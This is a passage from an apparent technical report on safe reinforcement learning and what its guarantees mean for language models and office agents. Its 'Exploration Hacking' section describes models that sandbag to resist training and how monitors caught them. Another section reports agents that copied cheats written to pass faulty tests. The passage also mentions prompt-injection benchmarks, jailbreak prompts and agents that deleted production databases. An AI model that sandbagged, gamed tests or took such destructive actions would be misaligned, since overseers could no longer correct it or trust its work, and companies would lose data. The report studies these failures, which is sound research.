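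Vignola and colleagues start from a model instead of a policy. Their proof requires a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays below the limit by a fixed amount in every environment that bound allows. This suits robotics, where engineers often have a good simulator. But if the simulator's error exceeds the stated bound, the supposedly safe policy may not be safe.

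### Is "refuse everything" a safe policy?

Refusing every request seems to be an obvious safe starting policy for a language model, and no robot has one that is so easy to write down. If the cost function measures only harmful content, a fixed refusal has zero cost, so the slack equals the entire cost limit.

However, refusing can do harm. Suppose 0.5% of prompts come from people in an emergency, and the cost function assigns a cost of 1 to leaving one of them without help. Refusing every prompt then has an average cost of 0.005, five times a limit of 0.001. A learned cost model can also score a refusal as unsafe, as the one in Safe RLHF did.

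Refusals also provide almost no information. In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, an agent either follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero, so it never reveals what would have happened if the agent had acted. They show that if similar situations have similar outcomes, a cautious agent can still learn by acting only in situations close enough to familiar ones. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss tends to zero. Their bound on lost reward grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that describe a situation, so it is of little use for text.

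Chatbot developers can largely avoid this problem by exploring in the laboratory, where a model can generate a thousand dangerous answers and people can label them without any user seeing them. Safe exploration becomes a serious problem when training uses live conversations, or when the system's actions have effects outside the laboratory.

An agent may be able to decline a task safely before starting it, but stopping halfway is often unsafe. Suppose a hospital assistant is moving prescriptions to a new database and has deleted a patient's old record but not yet written the new one. If it stops there, the patient has no prescription. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that control systems can't avoid a violation by ending the interaction just before an unsafe state. Wendl and colleagues likewise criticise an earlier method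 for relying on an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" in any state.

Designers can sometimes build such a stop. If the database treats each transfer as a single transaction, it automatically undoes a half-finished transfer, so the assistant can stop at any point. This works for operations the system can reverse. An agent that has already sent half of a batch of emails needs another fallback, and someone has to show that the fallback is safe from any state the agent might be in.

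### When the model affects what training explores

All these proofs assume that the algorithm controls exploration, either by adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried or by giving every action some probability, and that the system then tries those actions. A language model, however, generates its own training data, so the algorithm can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces.

Rarely sampling better answers limits training even when nothing is wrong with the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers score the same, the rewards provide no learning signal. When each answer has a 0.1% chance of being better than usual, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a better answer.

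Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) ask in *Exploration Hacking* whether a model could resist training by deliberately avoiding the behaviour that training is meant to strengthen. They fine-tuned models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on selected tasks in biology and AI research, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the lost performance. Some models resisted throughout the training runs while performing normally on related tasks.

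They also tested frontier models that nobody had trained to resist. When a prompt told these models only that they were in training, they rarely resisted. Given detailed information about the training and a motive to resist it, some models reasoned about avoiding the update and scored lower. In another test, where the models found the information in files, a language model judge classified 18% of responses as exploration hacking when the files held the least information and 23% when they held the most.

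Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't resist training spontaneously. The 18% figure makes that conclusion less reassuring, although even the least informative files gave the models some information about their training. The tests of frontier models also involved no actual training, so they don't show that any of these models could keep up the behaviour while its weights were changing.

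Monitors easily detected the purpose-trained models, whether they had access to the models' reasoning or only to their actions. Adding random noise to the weights also exposed the hidden ability. Supervised training on good examples restored it within 10 steps on one set of biology questions and about 100 on a set of coding tasks. But these models reasoned openly about underperforming, and all came from one model family trained with one reinforcement learning algorithm. Models that hide their reasoning might be harder to detect.

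All of this is compatible with a convergence theorem. If a model gives a response with probability 10⁻⁹, a sampled gradient is still correct on average, but a million samples have only a 0.1% chance of including that response. If the model can change its behaviour in response to being trained, coverage may change during training, so a developer can't assume that it stays at the level measured on the reference model.

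The problem may be harder to notice with a cost than with a reward. If a model avoids high-reward behaviour, the reward curve stays flat, which a developer might investigate. But if it avoids harmful behaviour only during training, the measured cost is low, so the Lagrange multiplier falls to zero and the run looks just like successful convergence. This is an inference from how the multiplier works, as Jang and colleagues did not test training with a cost constraint.

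Supervised examples help because they put the missing behaviour into the training data whether or not the model would have produced it. Developers can usually find good examples for a coding task, but to find examples of a harmful behaviour, they have to know what it looks like and which situations trigger it.

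## Can a constrained decision process describe an open-ended agent?

Every theorem so far, including those for changing worlds, models the task as a CMDP or something close to it. Wachi and colleagues' version has fixed sets of states and actions, episodes of a fixed length, costs that add up, and a single policy with access to the current state.

A constrained decision process describes a delivery robot fairly well. But it would leave out much of the job if a company gave a language model access to its email, files and payments and left it to run the office for six weeks, answering suppliers, filing contracts and paying invoices. Even if the training algorithm worked perfectly, its guarantee would apply to that incomplete description of the job.

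### States and actions that nobody can list

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for office agents on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and expenses. The state is every entry in every table of the database. A real company may have thousands of tables, so they call the state space "intractably large". An action is a tool together with its settings, some of which are free text, so the number of actions is also enormous.

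A theorem can still hold when the sets of states and actions are very large. The averaged bound of Ding and colleagues, for instance, doesn't depend on the number of states. It is harder to meet the requirements that both sets stay fixed and that the state contain everything relevant to what happens next. The sets would change if the company connected a payroll system in the fourth week, or if the agent wrote a script that did something none of its tools can do. A state built from the company's tables would also be incomplete, because the effect of an email depends on what the supplier already knows.

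A constrained decision process can always be made to describe an open-ended agent by defining the state as everything the agent has seen and done so far. But the history keeps getting longer, so no state repeats during a run, and a table filled in during one week has no entries for the next week's states. The agent's behaviour then depends on how well its network generalises to new histories. The convergence theorems for networks account for this only through an error term that nobody can measure.

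### When a mistake ends the episode for good

An episodic CMDP starts each episode afresh, whatever happened in the last one, but companies don't get a fresh start after an agent causes damage. In April 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor had deleted a company's database in nine seconds. In October, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the programme was a Swedish reality competition.

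Suppose the office agent has a 1% chance each week of destroying the company's records. If destroying them has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 a week, the agent meets the limit. When each week is a separate episode, the agent destroys the records in an average of one episode in a hundred, and a reset restores them before the next. Without the reset, the chance that the company still has its records after a year is 0.99⁵², or about 59%.

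Adding up costs can also give the worst outcome a lower total than a series of minor harms. If every harmful act costs 1, an agent that misdirects one email a week has a cost of 6 after six weeks. An agent that destroys everything on the first morning has a cost of 1, because it can do no further harm. Designers can correct this by assigning a much larger cost to destruction or, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe, by making every violation lead to an absorbing failure state, which the system never leaves, with a heavy penalty.

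So a CMDP can represent irreversible harm, but learning about that harm is difficult because each visit to the failure state outside a simulator destroys a company. Wachi and colleagues point out that conventional algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy can eventually get from any state to any other, and that this assumption fails when an agent can't recover from a catastrophic action. They describe a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that drops the assumption and instead requires the agent to be able to return to its safe starting state.

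The requirement to be able to return is sensible for files. The office agent could move a contract to the recycle bin but not empty the bin. For email, the requirement would forbid almost everything, because nobody can unsend a message that a supplier has read. Somebody has to decide which irreversible actions are acceptable, and the requirement doesn't help with that.

### When every step is permitted

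Suppose the agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note, and a week later emails the note to someone outside the company. The agent's job includes both reading certificates and emailing notes to outsiders, so only the sequence as a whole is a leak.

An additive cost on reading and sending can't express a ban on leaking a certificate's private contents. Reading a certificate without sending anything should cost 0, and so should sending a note without private contents. Reading and sending must therefore each cost 0, so a leak that combines them also costs 0 and stays within even the strictest limit.

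The standard repair is to put the missing history into the state. If the state records which private data each document contains, the designers can assign a cost of 1 to sending a note that contains private data. With 100 private records and 100 documents, this takes 10,000 yes-or-no entries, which have about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible combinations. A program can easily store 10,000 entries, but a theorem about tabular policies assumes a table with a row for every combination.

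The certificate example comes from *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), a method that leaves the agent's policy unchanged and puts a gate in front of its tools. Before each action, a simple formula scores its risk from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the gate stops the run and hands control to a person or a sandbox.

To choose the threshold, Yu and colleagues replay logged runs and check each one against a harm ledger. The ledger covers everything the agent did before the gate stopped it, and once a harmful event is in the ledger it stays there, even if the agent later repairs the damage. The method picks the highest threshold at which

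(1 + number of logged runs with harm) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of logged runs and α is the risk budget. With 492 runs and a budget of 5%, at most 23 may contain harm. This is a conformal method, a type of statistical calibration. It guarantees that the probability of harm in a new run is at most α, averaged over the possible calibration sets, if the new run comes from the same source as the logged ones.

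Counting whole runs matters because the rate per step can be low even when many runs end in harm. If one run in five ends in a leak and every run has 20 steps, only 1% of the steps are harmful. Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker may plant instructions in tool responses. They used 984 logged runs from each of two language models with 14 billion parameters. With a 5% budget for the harmful-step rate, one model's rate was 2.7%, but 13.3% of its runs contained harm, the same as with no gate.

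The gate also needs the right evidence. Suppose it can't tell harmful emails from harmless ones, and 20% are harmful. To get harm down to 5%, it must block at least three quarters of the harmless ones. G-CARB therefore links earlier records to the proposed action when they share an identifier or a distinctive piece of text with it, and scores the action using only the linked records.

When the budget applied to whole runs, G-CARB kept average harm to 3.5% for one model and 4.1% for the other, against 13.3% and 22.5% without a gate. But with the gate, the first model's agent completed only about 17% of tasks without human help, compared with 44% without it, and nearly every run of the second model was stopped. A gate given the same number of earlier records, chosen at random, did about as well, so on this benchmark the benefit came from giving the formula fewer records rather than from how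 they were selected.

The links did help in runs that Yu and colleagues built to test them, which contained 80 leaks and 240 harmless near misses. G-CARB stopped every leak and none of the near misses, while a gate that saw the full history stopped a third of the near misses. But when they removed both the tracking information and the exact text that linked each leak to its source, G-CARB missed all the leaks. A language model that summarises a document instead of copying from it could have the same effect. The ledger also looks for exact text, so it may not count such leaks.

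The method would also be hard to calibrate for an agent that works for weeks. A budget of 1% requires at least 99 logged runs without a gate. At six weeks each, these would take more than eleven years to run one after another, though a company could run many copies at once in a simulated office.

### Facts that nobody sees

A CMDP policy chooses actions based on the state, but an office agent has access only to what its tools return. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee, and the system reports success both times. A hidden rule lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three pieces of equipment, which triggers a second rule that takes away everything the employee is no longer cleared to have. Both assignments were allowed as far as the agent could see, but the first, though valid when the agent made it, set off these rules.

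The environment has more than 4,000 such rules and 55 longer workflows. When Gupta and colleagues let agents read a log of every database change, their success rate rose by as much as seven times, so many failures came from missing information. But real companies often can't provide such logs, which are slow and expensive and may require special access.

Hidden changes also undermine safety filters. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) turn a company's policies into code that approves, questions or blocks each action. They note that even a correct check can make the wrong decision if the state it receives is wrong or incomplete. Their system therefore uses past runs to guess at hidden rules, then tests those guesses. On the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues, it safely completed 5 to 15 percentage points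 more tasks than the strongest competing method. However, the tests run in a fresh copy of the environment, which a company would have to build.

Some facts are hidden from the overseer as well. Suppose a fraudster has replaced a supplier's bank details, and the agent pays an invoice that matches every record. Neither the agent nor the person checking its work can tell that the payment is harmful. During training, the Lagrange multiplier responds only to measured cost. If overseers discover half of the wrongful payments, a measured cost of 0.01 means a true cost of 0.02. Unlike a flaw in a learned cost model, this error can remain even when overseers judge every payment correctly given the evidence.

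### When agents copy each other

A company with one office agent may soon have several working from the same files. Each agent's environment then includes the others, and it keeps changing if they are still learning. But *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, that agents can affect one another's behaviour even when none of them is learning.

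The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by writing code to fit it. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work. The table shows results for one OpenAI model, which Vaid used for most of the experiments.

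| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, but none on this one | 70% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In the same networks, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

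The 70% compares with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat on the earlier problem. Even that baseline is high. Vaid traced much of the cheating by agents with no example to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

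All of these agents had fixed weights, so their policy stayed the same and only the text in front of them changed. If a cheat has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, this model is within the limit when it works alone. Judging by the 4% and 94% figures, it would exceed the limit in a team if more than about one record in fifteen contained an accepted cheat. A convergence proof for an agent trained alone covers the records it met in training, which contain no teammates.

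Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the effect may differ in office work. It also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Training can apparently prevent this kind of copying, but a developer would have to test for it with teammates present.

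### What richer models cost

Theorists have extended the basic CMDP in most of the ways an office agent would need. The extended versions are much harder to solve, and although some come with guarantees, these tend to be weaker.

For partial observation there is the constrained partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only signals about the state. The best policy may then depend on the whole history. Even with a known model, finding it is intractable in general, and learning a nearly optimal policy can take exponentially many samples. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove the first bounds on both reward and violation for an algorithm that learns such a policy from experience in a finite number of steps. Their algorithm remembers only the last l actions and the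 observations around them. The resulting error in expected reward or cost is at most

2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

where κ measures how quickly old information stops mattering.

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 49 cells, with four actions and five possible observations. If each new observation halves the influence of the past and γ is 0.9, keeping the error below 0.1 requires a memory spanning 11 actions. There are about 10¹⁵ possible memories of that length, and the algorithm needs a table entry for each. The guarantee also covers only the average over all training policies, so it doesn't apply to the final policy.

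The assumption that old information fades is a bigger problem for the office agent. If an email in the first week says not to pay a supplier until a dispute is over, it matters just as much in the fifth week, however many other emails have arrived since.

Risk-sensitive constraints limit bad outcomes instead of the average. A common choice is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over a fraction of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. This would detect the hospital robot that takes the shortcut all day on 30% of days. Its cost on the worst tenth of days is 10, compared with about 5 for the robot that takes the shortcut on a random 30% of trips. The two robots have the same occupancy measure but different CVaRs, so CVaR can't be a linear function of that measure. The proof of no duality gap relied on constraints being linear in the occupancy measure. Kushwaha and colleagues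 note that risk-sensitive constraints need specialised algorithms, which often add variables to the problem or use sample-based approximations.

A limit on every step is stricter still. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists eight algorithms for a fixed limit that must hold with probability 1. Seven have proofs of safety both during and after training, but only one of the eight has a proof that its reward is close to the best possible. A limit on every step also misses the leaked certificate unless the state records where the note's contents came from.

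With several agents, the model becomes a constrained Markov game. A central controller choosing for 16 agents with ten tools each would face 10¹⁶ joint choices at every step. For cooperative teams, Kushwaha and colleagues describe a method that updates one agent at a time and, in theory, keeps every agent's costs within their limits at each update. When agents have competing goals, the aim is an equilibrium in which no agent can increase its reward without breaking its own constraints. Algorithms for finding such an equilibrium are not well developed, and the guarantee no longer holds if any agent, such as one working for a supplier, deviates from its equilibrium policy.

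The office agent would need several of these extensions at once. Kushwaha and colleagues list partial observation, decentralised teams, competing agents and changing environments as open problems even when each is handled alone.

Changing the job to fit the CMDP may be more practical. A company can take a snapshot of its files every night, hold payments for a day, fix the list of tools and give the agent one short task at a time. Each step makes one of the CMDP's assumptions closer to true. These steps also make the agent less open-ended, but many companies might be happy to accept that when the agent handles payments and deletions.

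The table compares the basic model's assumptions with three cases, without such changes to the job.

| Assumption | Robot with known dynamics | Chat model | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed states and actions | Holds: positions, speeds and motor commands have known ranges | Holds on paper, with far too many possible texts to list | Fails when the company adds tools or the agent writes its own |
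| Full observation | Roughly holds if the sensors are good | The model sees the conversation but not the user's circumstances | Fails: software rules and other people change things out of sight |
| Episodes that reset | Holds in a simulator, and in the ward until the robot injures someone | Mostly holds if each conversation starts afresh, though harm to a user remains | Fails: deletions, payments and emails carry over |
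| Costs that add up | Holds for a count of collisions | Partly holds: harmless answers can combine into dangerous instructions | Fails unless the state tracks where information came from |
| One learner | Holds if the robot works alone | Mostly holds in a private conversation | Fails when agents share files or records |

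## What happens when safe reinforcement learning is run in practice?

A policy can break its safety limit even if it nearly meets a theorem's conditions, or stay within the limit with no theorem covering it. Researchers have measured how often policies break their limits, mostly using simulated robots so that they can count every collision without anyone getting hurt.

### The standard test

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated obstacle courses for robots that learn under constraints. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its three robots: a simple one called Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo. Each has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of targets, while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles called gremlins. The cost is 1 for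 every step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at the start of each episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 environments with constraints.

Safety Gym lets researchers set the cost limit, and they usually choose a total of 25 per episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot that meets this limit can still do something unsafe on one step in 40. A hospital would want a much stricter limit. Safety Gym also counts brushing against a vase the same as driving into a pillar.

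In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark after the software it relied on lost support. They added new robots, camera input, teams of agents, and running tasks with a speed limit, then compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

Ray and colleagues score an algorithm by its final reward, its final cost, and its cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. If every episode has 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes met a limit of 25 on average. Like weak violation, this measure lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a wildly oscillating run can have the same cost rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many comparisons report only the final policy's reward and cost, which leaves out the harm done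 in training.

### The bound that didn't help

CPO limits each policy update, and its theory bounds how far the new policy can exceed the cost limit. In the first results, it still did much worse than simple Lagrangian methods, which only adjust a penalty on cost. The table averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each. Ray and colleagues scaled the figures so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, scores 1.

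| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed about 41% of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods removed more than 97%, but gave up most of the reward to do so. CPO's higher reward doesn't make up for its violations, because Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it.

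This doesn't contradict CPO's theorem. At a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's bound can exceed the largest possible cost, as it did for the hospital robot. The theorem also doesn't cover the approximations in the code.

### Why learned costs come out too low

Even when the simulator's costs are all correct, the algorithm has to train a network, called the cost critic, to estimate the total future cost from each state, including costs many steps ahead. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that these estimates tend to be too low, and that this causes many of the violations seen in training.

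The bias comes from choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose a robot has two routes whose true future cost is 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is right on average, but an algorithm that reduces cost picks the route with the lower estimate. That estimate is 9 three times out of four and 11 otherwise, so it averages 9.5. With five such routes the average falls to about 9.06.

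The error then compounds, because the critic learns from its own estimates. Its target for each state is the cost of the current step plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Suppose every step costs 1 and γ is 0.9, so the true total is 10. If choosing the lower estimate takes 0.5 off at every step, the critic's value q settles where

q = 1 + 0.9 (q − 0.5)

which gives q = 5.5. Under a limit of 6, a policy with a true cost of 10 would then look safe.

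If the critic's error were the same in every state, it would do little harm, because it wouldn't change which action has the lowest estimated cost. An error concentrated in risky states is more dangerous because it makes a high-reward but unsafe action look acceptable. Finished episodes still show the true cost, and an ordinary Lagrangian method increases the penalty on cost in response. But the critic determines which actions receive that penalty, so the policy can keep choosing the unsafe ones.

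Gao and colleagues tested for this bias in CPO and in PID Lagrangian, a method that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier more smoothly. They ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes to find its true cost and compared this with the critic's estimate. The critic consistently underestimated the cost for both methods in several environments.

Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states that the robot has recently visited and adds an extra cost to similar states. The extra cost grows when the critic's estimates are too low and shrinks when they are too high. Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six random seeds and ten million steps per run. It substantially reduced violations and earned about as much reward as the comparison methods. On the four running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

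Inflating the critic's estimates was less effective than using the memory. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost, setting it to 5 led to more violations than setting it to 3. A common remedy for biased critics, in this case training two and using the higher estimate, reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

MICE also has a convergence theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain these results. It assumes a finite problem, a critic stored as a table, and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones that the memory is supposed to keep the robot away from. The proof also requires the extra cost to fade away, so its weight is multiplied by γⁿ at update n. For γ = 0.99, that factor is about 0.00004 after 1,000 updates. The guarantee therefore describes what happens once the extra cost has disappeared. The evidence for MICE comes from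 the experiments, which used simulators that report costs without noise.

### Newer comparisons

Another cause of violations is the delay before the price reacts. In the thirty-step example at the start, the model was already giving the risky response 44% of the time at step 1, against a limit of 30%, and the price was still zero. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a second charge that applies as soon as the policy is over the limit. In its simplest form the charge is

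α × (excess over the limit) / (size of the cost gradient)²

where α is a number between 0 and 1. It is larger where cost responds weakly to changes in the policy, and smaller where a strong push would overshoot. At step 1 of the example, with α = 0.3, the extra charge would be about 0.69, when the correct price is 1.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds, ten million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the reward for seven of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

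| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid, running | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper, running | 1,639 (28.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Point, goals | 22.6 (26.9) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| Point, buttons | 7.0 (25.0) | 9.1 (24.1) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Car, goals | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.1 (24.0) |
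| Car, buttons | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.70 (23.4) |

CPO does better here than in 2019. It stays well within the limit on two of the running tasks but clearly exceeds it on three of the four navigation tasks, by as much as a third. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit three times in the table, by amounts small enough to be noise, though it also averaged 30.5 on a swimming task. PCPO, which projects the policy back after each update, met the limit on the three running tasks in the table, but its reward with the Ant was only 1,729, and it averaged 27.1 when steering Point to its goals.

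CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. Belouadah and colleagues also say that it consistently achieves the best returns on the running and swimming tasks, but their own figures for HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, contradict this. CSPO's return there was 2,008, while four other methods that stayed within the limit had higher returns, up to 2,871.

These scores cover the last 100 of 500 training epochs, so they average over many policies rather than measuring only the final one. They are also interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This makes comparisons between algorithms steadier, but it could hide a run or a stretch of training that went badly wrong.

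Belouadah and colleagues report violations during training separately. With the Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit in about 122 epochs. CSPO took about 5 epochs to get back within the limit and PPO-Lagrangian about 14, so CSPO's violations were shorter but more frequent. When steering Point to its goals, CSPO exceeded the limit in fewer epochs than PPO-Lagrangian (66 against 112) and recovered faster.

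CSPO's theorem shows convergence to an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the network no longer help. Reaching it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps, and it need not be close to the best safe policy. As in the language model experiments of Li, Ju and Shroff, CSPO's code uses clipped PPO updates instead of the steps in the proof.

### Learning from recordings

Some developers can't let a system explore, so they have to train it on existing records. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for doing this on 38 simulated tasks in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each result is an average over three safety limits, three random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes, so a policy could break the strictest limit and still pass.

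On the Safety Gym tasks, a Lagrangian method called BCQ-Lag had an average cost of 3.3 times the limit. A simpler method, which discards the unsafe recordings and imitates the rest, averaged 0.75 times the limit. The new method, B2R, also keeps only the safe recordings, but it relabels each one as if its cost had equalled the limit, so that the network learns to associate the limit with every kind of safe behaviour in the data. B2R averaged 0.73 times the limit with a higher reward than simple imitation, and met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. Its cost was about twice the limit on two of the other three, both of which involve driving a car in a circle.

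Su and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that a run of B2R stays within its cost limit, assuming that the network predicts costs accurately. For a run of 1,000 steps that cost at most 1 each, with a limit of 25, the bound is at most about 71% even if the predictions are perfect, so the method's measured results are more informative than its guarantee.

### Safe RLHF's three rounds

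Safe RLHF is the best-known test of a Lagrangian method on a language model. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter instruction-following model, in three rounds. Human evaluators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. People and GPT-4 also rated the final model as more helpful, so it hadn't become safer just by refusing everything.

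Dai and colleagues also tried fixed weights on harm instead of adjusting the weight during training. Very high or low fixed weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjusted weight. This is good evidence that adjusting the weight during training helps in practice, even for a network and a learned measure of harm that the convergence theorems don't cover.

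The 2.45% figure applies to one set of prompts, which the method's developers chose. On the JailbreakBench prompts that Pandit and colleagues used, only 57% of responses from a model trained with the same method were safe. The two results come from different training runs and prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much safety the model lost. But the results show that a low rate of harm on one set of prompts is weak evidence of safety on prompts written to defeat the model's safeguards. Training settings matter too, since the plain primal-dual method was unstable at the large step sizes that Li, Ju and Shroff used.

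### Machines outside the simulator

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026) lists physical robots among the emerging directions that connect the theory of safe reinforcement learning to practice. Learned controllers have been running industrial equipment for longer than the word "emerging" suggests, but with other kinds of protection.

In 2018, DeepMind described a system that controlled the cooling of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the best one that satisfied its safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. It then checked the chosen action against limits the operators had written, and the local control system checked it again before carrying it out. The operators could turn the AI off at any time, which returned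 the plant to its conventional rules. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. The system still cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average.

DeepMind and Google later tried reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, as Luo and colleagues report in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. It avoided actions that its model predicted would break a constraint, and the buildings' conventional controls served as a backup.

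In both cases, safety depended on explicit limits, a tested fallback and people who could intervene. An engineer can check each of these safeguards without knowing whether training converged. They suit cooling particularly well because temperatures change slowly and the system can safely return to the old controls.

Research on legged robots uses methods closer to those in the theorems. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim and colleagues trained walking controllers with explicit constraints on quantities such as joint angles, speeds and torques, then ran them on real robots. The constraints made the controllers easier to design because engineers could state a physical limit directly instead of searching for the right penalty. But they trained the controllers in a simulator, and a convergence proof for the simulator wouldn't cover its differences from the real robot. The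 evidence that the controllers worked on hardware came from trials with the robots.

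## What can statistical tests of a finished model certify?

Trials can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how training went. Suppose the hospital robot makes 100 independent trips without a collision. If its true chance of a collision were p per trip, the probability of this record would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is below 5% for any p above 0.0295. The 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is therefore about 3%. For n clean trials, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One collision in n trials raises it to about 4.7/n.

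Certifying a collision rate of at most 0.001 per trip takes about 3,000 trips without a collision. This calculation doesn't depend on assumptions about convexity, projections or the Slater gap. But the trials have to resemble real use, somebody has to notice every failure, and the policy has to stay the same afterwards. If engineers retrain the robot, they have to restart the count.

### A test at the end of training

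HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds a test of this kind to Safe RLHF. It has four steps:

1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a test set that training never touches.
2. Training produces a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit τ, which makes the candidate more likely to pass the test.
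3. The candidate answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. For m answers with mean cost c̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound on expected cost is U = c̄ + t s/√m, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted error probability δ.
4. If U is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 0 and δ is 0.1. The margin t s/√m is about 0.2. A candidate with a mean cost of −0.5 passes, but one with a mean cost of −0.1 fails, even though that mean is within the limit.

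The theorem guarantees that the probability of the algorithm returning a model over the limit is at most δ. The proof holds for any candidate model, however badly the optimisation went, so a developer no longer needs the assumptions about projections and convexity. The proof still assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

In the main experiment, the researchers ran the method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ = 0.1, and it never returned a model over the limit. By the 3/n rule, 30 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 10%, which would be just enough to support the theorem's guarantee. The evidence is slightly weaker than that because the runs resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed its test, so the experiment didn't show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

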